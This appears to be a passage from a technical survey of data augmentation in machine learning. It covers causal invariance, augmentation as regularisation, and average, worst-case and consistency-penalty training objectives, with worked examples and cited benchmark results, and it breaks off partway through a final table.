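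In this case the constraint reduces accuracy without improving robustness. If tracks depend on the animal and the ground in the same way everywhere, the pooled model's error never exceeds 10%, and the model does better wherever there is sand. Such augmentation would also be hard to carry out, because although a program can erase the tracks when it moves an animal from sand to grass, it would have to draw the right tracks when it moves one from grass to sand.

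Both procedures also need a hypothesis class that contains a good invariant predictor. Shao and colleagues' example with two background rules has no such predictor, so pooling cannot recover one.

### Invariance under three causal structures

A counterfactually invariant predictor is not always robust. Wang and Veitch assume that a hidden confounder links Z to the label, and that domains differ only in how often each value of this confounder occurs. They prove that these assumptions allow three kinds of causal structure. In the table, V is the part of the input that Z does not affect.

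| Structure | Example | What stays the same across domains | Effect on an invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| V causes the label, and the confounder does not affect the label in any other way | Predicting a disease from tests that measure its causes and effects | The chance of each label, given V | The best predictor in one domain is the best in all |
| The label causes V | Detecting eye disease from damaged blood vessels | The distribution of V, given the label | Risk changes only with the share of each label |
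| V causes the label, and the confounder also affects it directly | Predicting whether readers find a product review helpful | The distribution of V | No guarantee without further assumptions |

Suppose an invariant classifier for eye disease misses 20% of sick patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. These rates stay the same at every clinic, but the classifier's risk is 6.5% where 10% of patients are sick and 11% where 40% are. If the share of sick patients differs little between two clinics, a classifier optimal at one will be nearly optimal at the other.

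With product reviews, the relationship between the text and the label can change between domains. Wang and Veitch suppose that cheerful people write more upbeat reviews and more readily judge a review helpful, and that book customers are more cheerful than electronics customers. A model that ignores the writer's mood still has to predict the votes of different readers in each domain. If book customers find 80% of detailed reviews helpful and electronics customers find only 40% helpful, predicting "helpful" for every detailed review gives an error of 20% for books and 60% for electronics.

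This limits the theorems of Wang and colleagues, because the equation Y = m(g(X), η) fixes the probability of each label given the causal feature. That matches the first row of the table, matches the second only if the share of each label stays constant, and generally does not match the third. Ilse and colleagues argue that in most such prediction problems the label causes the input, as when a disease damages blood vessels. But if the label is what an annotator writes down after looking at the image, the image causes the label and the equation becomes more plausible.

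The causal structure matters even more for IRM. Wang and Veitch tested it on a two-bit version of Colored MNIST in which the label causes the shape and the share of each label varies between domains. IRM still used the colour, but reweighting the data to equalise the shares fixed this. In a second version, where the shape causes the label, IRM worked without reweighting, and reweighting made the model give the same answer to every input. Ideal augmentation does not require knowing the structure, since it recovers the invariant predictor in all three cases.

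### What data alone cannot establish

All of these guarantees depend on knowing that the transformations leave the causal feature unchanged. If every cow in a dataset stands on grass and every camel on sand, the labels might record the animal or the habitat. Swapping the backgrounds keeps the labels correct in the first case but makes them wrong in the second. No calculation on the data can determine which case applies, because both produce the same images and labels with the same probabilities.

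A domain classifier does not solve this problem, because painting every image black would hide the domain perfectly but would also hide the label. Ilse and colleagues chose the strength of each transformation themselves so that it would not erase all the information. They acknowledge that in real applications one usually cannot verify that a transformation changes all of h_d, and that it may change parts of h_y.

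Learning the transformations from data requires a similar assumption. Wang and colleagues trained generative networks to translate images from one domain to another, for example from photographs to paintings, which assumes that whatever distinguishes the domains is irrelevant to the label. Wang and Veitch point out that transformations chosen by hand can also alter the label, since changing a bird's colour may change its species. They add that ready-made transformations often fail to cover every value of Z. Networks can also memorise the transformations used in training and then fail on new ones.

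Wang and Veitch still conclude that label-preserving augmentation will not hurt performance on new domains, but the effect of rotation on PACS suggests that this is too strong. Orientation fits their definition of a spurious factor, since it influences the picture and is correlated with the kind of object without determining it. But animals usually stand upright in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A model that ignores orientation copes better with upside-down animals, which are rare in all four domains, but loses a clue that is useful in all four.

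Better accuracy on a new domain does not show that augmentation worked by simulating an intervention. On PACS, the selected colour changes raised accuracy on sketches from 54.1% to 72.2%, as one would expect if the network had relied too much on colour. But domain classifiers trained with any one of these changes still identified the style of about 96% of held-out images, almost as many as with rotation or flips. Each change therefore left most of the evidence about the domain intact and simulated at most a small part of the intervention that the theory describes.

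## The sceptical view: augmentation helps for reasons other than invariance

Augmentation may have produced the gains on PACS for reasons other than simulating an intervention. Training on altered copies can also keep a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data, change which features it learns first, or make its training more random. If these effects produce most of the gain, a developer could get it without invariance, sometimes even from copies with wrong labels.

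### Noise as a penalty on large coefficients

Linear regression predicts a number y as w·x, a weighted sum of the input's features. Suppose we add fresh random noise e to each of the n training inputs at every step and keep the labels. The coordinates of e are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ². The expected squared error on one example is

E[(y − w·(x + e))²] = (y − w·x)² − 2(y − w·x)·E[w·e] + E[(w·e)²]

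The middle term is 0 because the noise averages to 0. The last term is σ²‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. Summing over the examples gives

Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + nσ²‖w‖²

Ridge regression with penalty nσ² minimises this same objective, so training on unlimited noisy copies gives the same model as training on the originals alone with that penalty. Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022) recall this classical result in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* before extending it to other transformations.

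Adding noise to the inputs of a linear regression breaks label invariance. If y = 2x, moving x from 3 to 3.5 changes the correct label from 6 to 7, but the noisy copy keeps the label 6. The augmentation can still lower the error. Suppose there are 10 examples of a single feature whose squares sum to 10, the true coefficient is 1, and the label noise has variance 10. Least squares then estimates the coefficient with an expected squared error of 1. Input noise with variance 1 halves the estimate, which reduces its variance to 0.25 and adds a squared bias of 0.25, for a total error of 0.5. But if the true coefficient is 3, the squared bias is 2.25 and the total error rises to 2.5.

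### Averaged features and a variance penalty

Dao, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, extend this kind of analysis to rotations, crops and blurs. They study kernel classifiers, which are linear in a set of features φ(x) that may themselves be complicated functions of the input. Let t be a random copy of x, and let ψ(x) be the average of φ(t) over the copies. For squared loss,

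E[(w·φ(t) − y)²] = (w·ψ(x) − y)² + Var(w·φ(t))

The first term is the loss of a model trained on averaged features, and the second penalizes outputs that vary between copies. With the noise above, the average is x itself and the variance of the output is σ²‖w‖², which gives ridge regression again. For other smooth convex losses, the split is approximate and the penalty is weighted by the curvature of the loss. With squared or logistic loss, the penalty does not depend on the labels.

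Sceptics can describe the penalty as ordinary regularisation, a restraint on the model's complexity. But the penalty is also smallest when the model gives every copy the same output. For rotated photographs, it discourages the coefficients that make the answer depend on orientation. Regularisation and invariance are therefore partly the same effect. They differ when the augmentation adds noise in every direction, because the only fully invariant linear model then has coefficients of zero, so full invariance is not the goal.

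Feature averaging and the penalty seem to matter to different degrees in different models. Dao and colleagues trained a kernel classifier on handwritten digits, with random rotations of up to 15 degrees in both training and testing. Augmentation raised its accuracy from 96.1% to 97.6%, and averaging the features without the penalty gave the same accuracy. For LeNet, a small neural network, averaging alone gave almost the same model as no augmentation. Dao and colleagues suggest that the penalty may dominate when a network learns its own features, although their theory assumes a convex loss, which LeNet does not have.

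### How the penalty can help or harm

Lin and colleagues derive the penalty that any augmentation imposes on a linear model, provided the augmented copies of each input average to the original. Suppose an augmentation sets each feature to zero with probability ½ and doubles it otherwise. A value of 4 becomes 0 or 8, with a mean of 4 and a variance of 16. The variance equals the square of the original value, so the penalty is heavier on coefficients of features with large values.

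Ridge regression penalises all coefficients at the same rate, which suppresses low-variance features the most. Random masking removes this imbalance by acting like ridge regression on features rescaled to equal variance. Masking makes the estimates less noisy, but the bias it adds does harm if a few high-variance features carry most of the signal. Lin and colleagues find this bias most damaging in regression with more coefficients than examples. It matters less with fewer coefficients, or in classification, where a prediction can shrink a lot without changing sign. They also show that models trained with augmentation by a group of transformations may generalise poorly when coefficients outnumber examples.

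Augmented copies whose average differs from the original input can cause further damage. For example, doubling every training input halves the fitted coefficients, so a regression model predicts half the right value on ordinary test inputs. A classifier that uses only the sign of the output is unaffected.

Lin and colleagues used their theory to design an augmentation that rotates the feature vector by a chosen angle in randomly selected planes. This is unrelated to rotating a photograph, and it generally changes the true label. In their simulations, it performed about as well as carefully tuned noise and was much less sensitive to tuning. This is good evidence that a linear model can benefit from augmentation that does not preserve labels.

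### Which features a network learns first

*Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) examines how a neural network comes to rely on one feature rather than another, which a penalty on coefficients does little to explain. In the paper's illustration, most cows in a dataset face right. A network learns to recognise right-facing cows and memorises the few left-facing ones by irrelevant details of their photographs. Flipping the images makes both directions equally common, so the network learns to recognise both.

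They prove a version of this using a multi-view data model, adapted from work by Allen-Zhu and Li. Each input consists of patches. One patch contains one of K useful features, whose sign gives the label, and another contains strong random noise that differs from image to image. The network can fit a training image in either of two ways, by learning its useful feature or by memorising its noise. Roughly, for a feature that appears in a share ρ of n images,

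time to learn the feature ∝ 1/ρ

time to memorise an image ∝ n/s

where s increases with the strength of the noise. The network learns the feature first if ρ is well above s/n. Once it fits all the training images, it has little reason to learn anything more.

Suppose there are 1,000 images, s is 100, and 5% of the animals face left. Ignoring constants, the threshold is 10%, so the network memorises the left-facing animals. Adding a flipped copy of each image gives 2,000 images, with half the animals facing each way, and lowers the threshold to 5%, so the network learns both directions. According to the theorem, a network trained without augmentation fits the training data perfectly but misclassifies close to half of the new images with rare features, here about 2.5% of all images. With augmentation, its test error is close to zero.

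The theorem covers a two-layer network, inputs with far more dimensions than there are examples, and a particular stopping time. It does not rule out that the network would learn the rare features if training continued. It also assumes that each transformation leaves the true label unchanged, because the transformation exchanges one useful feature for another that indicates the same answer. But the network does not have to become invariant to flips of every image.

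Shen and colleagues used experiments to separate this effect from two rival explanations. In the first experiment, they added a row of random pixels to photographs of cats and dogs, always in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. Moving the row up or down by at most two pixels during training improved accuracy on test images without the row. When the two starting positions were far enough apart, the row still identified the animal perfectly after the shifts. Augmentation had made the spurious feature harder to learn without breaking its correlation with the label, whereas the causal account attributes robustness to breaking that correlation.

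In the second, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. A network trained on half of the images plus one fixed altered copy of each was nearly as accurate as one trained on all 50,000. A single copy per image is unlikely to teach a network a general invariance. More data does not always improve accuracy, however. In a synthetic dataset with moderate noise, adding correctly labelled examples of an already common kind left accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

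### What augmentation is worth in extra images

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, measured the benefit of augmentation in extra training images. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, without augmentation on up to 192,000 images from CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10. They then trained it with augmentation on 48,000 images and used the earlier results to find how many unaugmented images would give the same accuracy. They trained every network for 60,000 steps, so the augmented ones did not train for longer.

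Left-right flips had an exchange rate of 1.88, which means that training on 48,000 images with flips worked about as well as training on 90,000 without them. Small random crops had a rate of 2.59. Colour changes had a rate of 0.93, which is slightly worse than no augmentation.

The rate depends on how much data there is. TrivialAug, here combined with flips and crops, applies one of 14 changes of colour or geometry at random. At 50,000 images it was worth about 100,000 extra ones, but its value fell quickly as the dataset grew. Flips gave less at first, but the fitted curves suggest they would keep helping up to about 350,000 images. Replacing each original with one TrivialAug copy gave a rate of only 0.70, while replacing it with 16 different copies gave 3.71. When data are scarce, the variety of the copies evidently outweighs their lack of realism.

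### Exact invariance and noisy training

Geiping and colleagues compared flip augmentation with three kinds of flip-invariant network. The first averages its predictions for an image and its mirror image, the second converts both to the same orientation before processing them, and the third has the symmetry built into its layers. All three did worse than augmentation on small and medium datasets and caught up on large ones. If invariance explained the whole gain from augmentation, these networks should have done as well on the smaller datasets too, so augmentation also helps there in some other way.

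In another experiment, they took one image from each of ten classes and made a dataset of their rotations. The network had to identify which of the ten images was shown at new angles. Flip and crop augmentations still helped, crops by a large amount, although no rotation can produce a flipped or cropped image. The test therefore did not directly measure invariance to flips or crops. But a crop of an image still shows that image, so its label stays correct, and the experiment does not show that augmentation works when its labels are wrong.

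Geiping and colleagues attribute the additional benefit to noise in training. Each training step adjusts the network's weights using the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of images, so the adjustments vary from batch to batch. Some researchers believe that this variation leads networks to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and that such networks generalise better. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with flips and crops. Flatness is the distance the weights can move in a random direction before the loss on the original images reaches 1.

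| Training method | Gradient noise at the end | Flatness |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| One new random copy of each image | 24.7 | 16.3 |
| Several new random copies of each image in the same batch | 15.7 | 11.9 |
| The same four copies of each image in every batch | 10.3 | 8.2 |

Averaging over several new copies of each image keeps the variety of the transformations but removes much of the noise, and most of the extra flatness disappears with it. This links noise to flatness, but the link from flatness to accuracy is weaker. Fort and colleagues, cited by Geiping and colleagues, found that using several copies of each image lowers test error. If the noise were the main benefit, we would expect test error to rise.

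The extra noise is consistent with the result that averaging over an orbit reduces variance, because that result compares losses at the same weights and these networks have reached different ones. An unaugmented network has nearly memorised its images by the end of training, so its gradients are small and vary little. Early in training, its gradients were noisier than those of the augmented networks. In a related experiment on images of clothing, Lyle and colleagues found that averaging a network's outputs over all four quarter turns during training reduced both the gradient noise and the training loss, but the network overfitted.

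### Invariance confined to familiar images

A network trained with augmentation may also learn the invariance only for inputs like its training data. Lyle and colleagues trained fully connected networks on either handwritten digits or images of clothing, rotating each image by a random multiple of 90 degrees. They then measured how much each network's output varied over the four orientations of a test image. The variation was low for new images of the kind used in training, but not for the other kind. As the network trained on digits became more consistent on digits, it became less consistent on clothing.

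A linear model trained on all rotated copies of its inputs becomes invariant to rotations of every possible input, provided the loss is strictly convex and the training inputs span the input space. Suppose the weights w minimise the average loss over all the copies. Rotating w has the same effect on this loss as rotating every copy, which only reorders them, so the rotated weights have the same loss. A strictly convex loss has only one minimum, so the rotated weights must equal w. Neural networks have many minima, and at some of them the network gives the same output for all rotations of a digit but not for all rotations of a shoe.

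The experiment shows that the network had not learned a general rule about rotation. The network did become consistent on the digits, so invariance may still have helped there. The finding is discouraging for robustness because a change in the data may bring the unfamiliar images on which the learned invariance fails.

### Which transformation protects against which shift

Most of these mechanisms explain better accuracy on data like the training data. They offer little help in choosing a transformation for data that will differ in a known way. Bouyahia and colleagues provide a clear example. They begin with a standard bound for losses between 0 and 1:

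expected generalisation gap ≤ √(I/(2n))

in absolute value, where I is the mutual information between the training data and the trained model, a measure of how much the model reveals about its examples. With 10,000 examples and 200 units of information, the gap is at most 10 percentage points. Augmentation can reduce I, but their extended bound adds a cost for the difference between augmented and original data, and another for sensitivity to the choice of transformations. They conclude that moderate transformations work best. This makes sense if the test data resemble the originals. A background swap changes most of an image, so such a bound counts it as costly, yet it was this large change that raised Roder and Schweighofer's accuracy on mismatched birds and backgrounds.

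The three-equation system of Arjovsky and colleagues shows the difference in numbers. There X₁ causes the label and X₂ is an effect of it, and with σ² = 10 ERM gives them weights of 0.09 and 0.91. Now add noise with variance 99 to the inputs during training:

noise on both features: weights of 0.08 and 0.16

noise on X₂ only: weights of 0.91 and 0.09

Adding noise to both features shrinks the model's weights overall but leaves X₂ with twice the weight of X₁. Adding noise to X₂ alone shifts weight to the cause, X₁, and as this noise grows the model approaches the causal predictor, Y = X₁. The penalty formula covers both cases, but choosing between them requires knowing which feature may change. Noise on X₂ alone protects against changes in X₂, but it raises the error on unchanged data from 0.91 to about 8.3.

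Geiping and colleagues found a similar divergence in real images. They tested their CINIC-10 networks on new CINIC-10 images, on the slightly different CIFAR-10 images, and on CIFAR-10 images corrupted by blur, noise and other distortions. The table gives the exchange rates for 48,000 training images.

| Augmentation | Same collection | CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right flips and crops | 3.79 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
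| Upside-down flips | 1.25 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 1.40 | More than any amount of extra data |
| Changes of perspective | 2.50 | 4.34 | More than any amount of extra data |

The rate of 4.34 and the entries in words rely on extrapolated curves, but the ranking of the augmentations still reverses between the original collection and the corrupted images. Flips and crops nearly quadrupled the value of the data on the original collection, but on corrupted images they reduced it to that of 12,000 unaugmented images. Blur reduced the data's value on the original collection and increased it on corrupted images. If augmentation acted only as a general regularizer, its benefits should not depend so strongly on how the test images had changed.

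Choosing a helpful augmentation still requires some knowledge of which features are relevant to the task, even though the sceptical theories seem to make that knowledge unnecessary. In Lin and colleagues' analysis, masking irrelevant features more often than relevant ones reduces the bias. If the relevant features are masked more often, the bound on the bias is no better than for a model that always predicts zero. Shen and colleagues suggest blurring photographs of cows because this removes the fine texture of the grass but keeps the animal's shape. The same blur would do harm if the task were to distinguish breeds by coat texture.

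The name of a transformation doesn't reliably show what it protects against. Training on changes of perspective greatly improved robustness to the corrupted images, even though none of those images contain such changes. This may be because recalculating the pixels after each change slightly blurs the image.

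## Average, worst case or consistency: how the assumption enters training

The same photographs and transformations can lead to different models, depending on how the developer uses the transformed copies in training. Pooled augmentation averages the loss over the copies. Worst-case augmentation trains on the copies with the highest loss. A consistency penalty adds to the loss when the model's answers on a photograph and its copies differ.

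### Four objectives

Suppose the allowed transformations include the one that changes nothing. For a model h, three of the objectives are risks on transformed data:

Average: R_avg(h) = E[mean over T of ℓ(h(T(X)), Y)]

One worst transformation for the whole distribution: R_one(h) = max over T of E[ℓ(h(T(X)), Y)]

A worst transformation for each input: R_each(h) = E[max over T of ℓ(h(T(X)), Y)]

The last two extend to any loss the risks from an attacker who commits in advance and from one who sees each input.

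The consistency penalty instead keeps the ordinary risk and adds a term:

E[ℓ(h(X), Y)] + λ·E[max over T of D(h(X), h(T(X)))]

Here D measures how far apart two outputs are and is 0 when they are equal. Some versions use a random T instead of the worst one. The larger λ is, the closer the penalty comes to a hard constraint that h(T(x)) = h(x). The penalty uses no labels, so a developer can also compute it on unlabelled photographs.

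The three risks always satisfy

R_avg(h) ≤ R_one(h) ≤ R_each(h)

The left inequality holds because R_avg is the average of the model's risks under the separate transformations and R_one is the largest of them. For the right inequality, the loss under any fixed transformation T is, on every photograph, at most the highest loss that any transformation causes on that photograph. The expected loss under T is therefore at most R_each. This holds for every T, including the worst one, whose expected loss is R_one.

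Suppose a classifier misclassifies 2% of photographs when they are upright, 10% when tilted left and 18% when tilted right, and never misclassifies the same photograph in two positions. Then R_avg is 10%, R_one is 18% and R_each is 30%.

R_each is at most k times R_avg, because the largest of k non-negative losses is at most their sum. If the average risk is zero, the other two risks are zero as well, so the choice among the three matters only when some mistakes remain. With three transformations, an average risk of 1% guarantees a per-input risk of at most 3%, but with several hundred transformations the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

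The risks also correspond to different changes in the data. R_avg is the right measure if people will hold their cameras at random angles, with the same frequencies as in training. R_one covers a new camera that tilts every photograph the same way, and any random mixture of tilts that does not depend on the photograph. R_each allows for such dependence, whether it comes from an attacker or from a correlation in the world.

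Backgrounds show why this matters. Take equal numbers of cows and camels, a classifier that looks only at the ground, and two transformations that paste the animal onto grass or onto sand. The classifier is wrong on half of the photographs when all the animals stand on grass, and on half when they all stand on sand, so R_one is 50%. If the cows stand on sand and the camels on grass, it is always wrong. Of the three risks, only R_each, which is 100%, covers this reversal. R_one would cover it too if the list included a transformation that gives each animal its less usual background. (The set of all causal invariant transformations is rich enough to include it, which is why a single maximum sufficed in the second theorem of Wang and colleagues.)

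### Training against one worst transformation

To minimise R_one, Montasser and colleagues select the hypothesis with the lowest empirical error under whichever transformation is worst for it:

minimise over h: max over T of (1/m)·Σ 1{h(T(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ}

The transformations need not form a group. The analysis treats "transform the photograph with T, then apply h" as a classifier in its own right. The class of all such combinations is written H∘T. On the order of

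(VC(H∘T) + log(1/δ))/ε²

examples are enough to make the empirical error of every combination close to its true error. The selected hypothesis then has a worst-case risk within ε of the lowest in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ.

For k transformations, VC(H∘T) is at most on the order of VC(H) + log k, so doubling the number of transformations adds only a constant to this bound. A learner that had to collect photographs separately in k domains would need examples in proportion to k. Montasser and colleagues attribute the difference to knowing the transformations in advance, since one photograph then provides an example for all k domains.

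Linear transformations can add nothing at all, even if there are infinitely many of them. Flips, shifts, masks and rotations are linear because each new pixel is a weighted sum of old ones, so T is a matrix. Suppose the network starts by multiplying the image by a matrix W and passes the result to a function f. On a transformed image it computes

f(W(Tx)) = f((WT)x)

which is what the same network with first-layer weights WT computes on the original. For example, if the first layer computes 3a + b from two pixels a and b, then on the mirror image it computes a + 3b, so swapping the two weights has the same effect as flipping the image. Every combination of a hypothesis and a transformation is therefore already in the class, and VC(H∘T) is no larger than VC(H).

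Montasser and colleagues list convolutional networks among the architectures their result covers, but the proof requires a first layer that can take any weights. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position, so combining it with a rotation generally gives a matrix that no convolutional layer can have. The result also concerns only the number of examples needed, so the best hypothesis in the class may still have a high worst-case risk.

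Other transformations can require many more examples. In the paper's lower bound, VC(H) is 1 but VC(H∘T) is at least k, and any proper learner needs on the order of k examples. Suppose k = 100 and there are 300 points. For each choice of 100 points, one transformation moves all 300 to a separate region, and one hypothesis labels the moved versions of the chosen 100 "no" and everything else "yes". The true label is always "yes", and 100 of the original points never occur in the data. The hypothesis for those missing points is therefore correct on the data under every transformation.

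After a learner has seen 100 different points, the missing ones must be among the other 200, but it has to guess which they are. On average, 50 of the points it guesses do occur. These make up a quarter of the data, so the error is 25% under the corresponding transformation. Answering "yes" everywhere would solve the problem, but that rule is not in the class. Shao and colleagues' example with 200 positive numbers had the same difficulty. The paper leaves open whether learners that can use rules outside the class need fewer examples in general.

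### Solving the worst case by repeated ERM

Developers usually have a program for empirical risk minimisation (ERM) but not one for minimising the worst-case error across transformations. If some hypothesis is right under every transformation, running ERM once on all the transformed copies is enough. Otherwise, pooling the copies in this way can select a hypothesis whose worst-case error is not the lowest. Suppose hypothesis A has errors of 0%, 0% and 45% under three transformations, and hypothesis B has an error of 20% under each. Pooling selects A because its average error is lower (15% against 20%), although its worst-case error is more than twice B's.

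Montasser and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a learner that chooses hypotheses and an adversary that chooses transformations. All k transformations start with equal weight. In each round, the algorithm runs ERM on a sample of transformed examples drawn according to the current weights, then raises the weights of the transformations on which the new hypothesis does badly. It stops after (8 ln k)/ε² rounds and makes each prediction with a hypothesis picked at random from those rounds.

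In each round, ERM does about as well on the weighted mixture as the hypothesis with the lowest worst-case error, and that hypothesis's error on any mixture is at most its worst-case error. The weights move towards the transformations that produce high error, so over all the rounds the average error on the mixtures comes close to the average error under the single worst transformation. The randomly chosen hypothesis therefore has a worst-case risk within ε of the best possible.

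With 100 transformations and ε = 0.1, the method needs about 3,700 rounds. Each round trains a model, so the method takes a lot of compute for large networks.

Minimising the worst case can also be the wrong goal. In one of the paper's examples, a hypothesis has errors of 1%, 1% and 49% under three transformations, while another has 49% under all three. Their worst cases are equal, so minimising the worst case may return the second. A single transformation that no hypothesis can handle, such as a blur that hides the animal, is enough to cause this. Montasser and colleagues propose two remedies, with guarantees based on the same VC dimension. One selects the hypothesis that achieves a low error under as many transformations as possible. The other measures how far each error exceeds the lowest that any hypothesis achieves under that transformation, and minimises the largest excess. In the example,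 the largest excess is 0 percentage points for the first hypothesis and 48 for the second.

### What a consistency constraint changes

If a hard constraint makes a model give the same answer on a photograph and all its copies, the model's loss is the same on all of them. R_avg, R_one and R_each are then equal, so it does not matter which one the developer minimises. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) proves that the constraint does not raise the lowest achievable R_each, provided that the augmentation sets are disjoint and the model class contains every invariant function.

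The proof resembles that of Wang and colleagues' second theorem. If we replace a model's answers across each augmentation set with its answer on one member of that set, the resulting model is invariant and its loss is at most the original model's worst-case loss. So for any model, some invariant model has a worst-case loss at least as low. All the risks agree for invariant models, so minimising the ordinary risk under the invariance constraint also minimises R_each.

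Real networks satisfy the constraint only approximately, so the choice of objective matters again. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml trained networks on CIFAR-10 to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. They tested each test image under 775 combinations of rotation and shift, and counted it as correct only if the network classified all 775 versions correctly. The penalty in the table is the KL divergence between the label probabilities the network predicts for an image and for its copy.

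| Training | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy under the worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and small shifts, no rotations | 92.1% | 9.5% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| The worst of ten random copies | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Original images, with a penalty on one random copy | 89.3% | 73.5% |
| Original images, with a penalty on the worst of ten copies | 90.8% | 77.3% |

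Adding the penalty to random copies improved worst-case accuracy slightly more than searching for bad copies did, and took much less computation. Keeping the penalty and computing the loss on the worst copies gave 77.5%, so the choice of loss hardly mattered once the penalty was included. The researchers tuned λ on the same worst-case test accuracy that they report, which favours the penalised methods, but they found an advantage over a wide range of λ values. A network with quarter turns and reflections built into its layers reached 16.9% without rotated training images and 71.6% with them.

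On CIFAR-10, all the methods that used rotations lowered accuracy on the original images. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers that naturally appear at various angles, the penalty did not lower it. Accuracy on the original images was 95.5% without rotations, 94.0% with random rotations and 96.2% when the penalty compared each original with a random copy. This pattern fits a second theorem in the paper, which shows that robustness does not reduce accuracy on the original distribution if an image's position within its augmentation set carries no information about the label.

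### Why consistency can need fewer examples

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, compare pooling with a consistency constraint in linear regression. There are N examples with d features, and the noise in the labels has variance σ². In the simplest case, the augmentation alters d_aug of the features without changing the correct label, so the true coefficients of those features are zero. The expected excess risk, measured on the originals and copies together, is

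with the constraint: σ²(d − d_aug)/N

with pooling: σ²(d − d_aug + d′)/N

where d′ is between 0 and d_aug and depends on the copies. The constraint forces the coefficients of the altered features to be exactly zero and leaves only the others to estimate. Pooling still estimates all d of them from noisy labels.

A single feature shows where d′ comes from. Suppose the augmentation doubles a feature x that has no effect on y and is uncorrelated in the sample with the other features. Each example then provides the pairs (x, y) and (2x, y), and the pooled coefficient is

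Σ(xy + 2xy)/Σ(x² + 4x²) = 0.6·Σxy/Σx²

This is 60% of the estimate without augmentation, so much of the noise remains, and the feature adds 0.9 to d′. If the augmentation flips the sign of the feature instead, the numerator is Σ(xy − xy) = 0, so pooling alone gives the right coefficient, zero, and d′ does not increase.

With 50 examples, 30 features and σ² = 1, doubling 20 uncorrelated features gives an excess risk of 0.2 with the constraint and 0.56 with pooling. Part of this gap comes from counting the doubled copies in the risk. On the original inputs alone, the excess risks are 0.2 and about 0.34. If the augmentation instead flips the signs of those 20 features, both methods have an excess risk of 0.2. A sign flip and the identity form a group, and averaging over the whole group removes the unwanted coefficients, as it did in Lawrence and colleagues' analysis. The constraint's advantage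 therefore depends on the copies not cancelling exactly, which is typical when a program draws a few copies at random.

Yang, Dong and colleagues found the same tendency in a neural network. They trained it on 10,000 images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions. With one copy per image, accuracy was 67.9% with pooling and 70.1% with a consistency penalty. With 15 copies, the figures were 69.3% and 70.3%, so the extra copies closed about half the gap.

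However, the penalty needs tuning. In a run with seven copies per image, pooling reached 69.4%, while the penalty reached about 70.5% with λ set to 5 or 10 and about 68.6% with λ set to 1 or 20. The penalty also did worse than pooling when the researchers applied ten transformations in a row to each image, probably because the resulting images often no longer showed the labelled object.

Consistency may reduce training time as well as the number of examples needed. Kurtulus, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *Tied-Augment* that plain flips and crops improve performance only after more than 5 passes through the training data, and RandAugment only after more than 90. They address this by controlling how similar the network's internal features are for different augmented copies of an image.

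### The value of knowing the pairs

Pooling treats the original and its copy as two unrelated examples, while a consistency penalty uses the fact that one was made from the other. Wang and colleagues used RICE to test how much this matters. RICE adds to the ordinary loss a penalty on the transformation that most changes the model's output.

The first test of RICE used handwritten digits in colour. Each of the ten digits had two possible foreground colours and two background colours in training, but random colours in the test. The transformed copy of each image was the original black-and-white digit. RICE reached 96.9% accuracy on the test images. ERM, trained on the same coloured and black-and-white images, reached 13.3%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The best of five other methods reached 28.1%.

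The gap is so large partly because of the chosen transformation. Black-and-white copies leave colour correlated with digit in the coloured images, so a network can fit all the training images by using colour where there is any and shape where there is none. RICE prevents this solution by requiring the same output for both images in a pair. Random recolouring would have broken the correlation directly, as random changes of hue did for Ilse and colleagues. The result shows that pairing can make a weak transformation effective, but not that pooling fails whenever colour is spurious.

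On PACS, Wang and colleagues used their generative networks to redraw each training image in the styles of the other training domains, and tested on the remaining domain. They also ran ERM on the same generated images, which separates the effect of the penalty from that of the extra images.

| Held-out domain | ERM | ERM with generated images | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 97.2% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
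| Art | 84.7% | 84.9% | 87.8% |
| Cartoons | 80.8% | 81.2% | 84.3% |
| Sketches | 79.3% | 80.5% | 84.7% |
| Average | 85.5% | 85.7% | 88.4% |

The generated images alone added 0.2 points to the average, and RICE added another 2.7. The ERM column comes from an earlier benchmark by other researchers, so comparing the last two columns is more informative. RICE lost slightly on photographs and gained most on sketches, where plain ERM did worst.

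When a program makes the copies, it can record which original each one came from, so pairing them takes no extra work. Pairs are not available when a developer has only separate collections, such as photographs of some dogs and sketches of others. Methods like IRM are usually used in this second situation. IRM reached 15.8% when it was given the black-and-white digits as a second domain.

### Robust models that are not invariant

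In *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) measured worst-case accuracy and invariance separately. The theorem of Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml might suggest that the model with the highest worst-case accuracy is also the most invariant. Wang, Huang and colleagues trained networks on upright images and images rotated by 60 degrees, then tested them at 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Robustness, their measure of worst-case accuracy, is the share of images that the network classifies correctly at all five angles.

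The invariance score uses all the test images with one label, each rotated to the five angles. Each rotated image is compared with the five images in this collection whose outputs are most similar to its own, and the score is the average share of those five that are rotations of the same original. It is 100% if the rotations of each image always have the most similar outputs, and usually at least 20%, because one of the five is the image itself.

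The table gives accuracy on upright images, robustness and invariance, in that order. The penalties differ in how they measure the distance between the outputs for the two positions.

| Training | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 99.2%, 28.9%, 20.6% | 88.5%, 15.3%, 47.3% |
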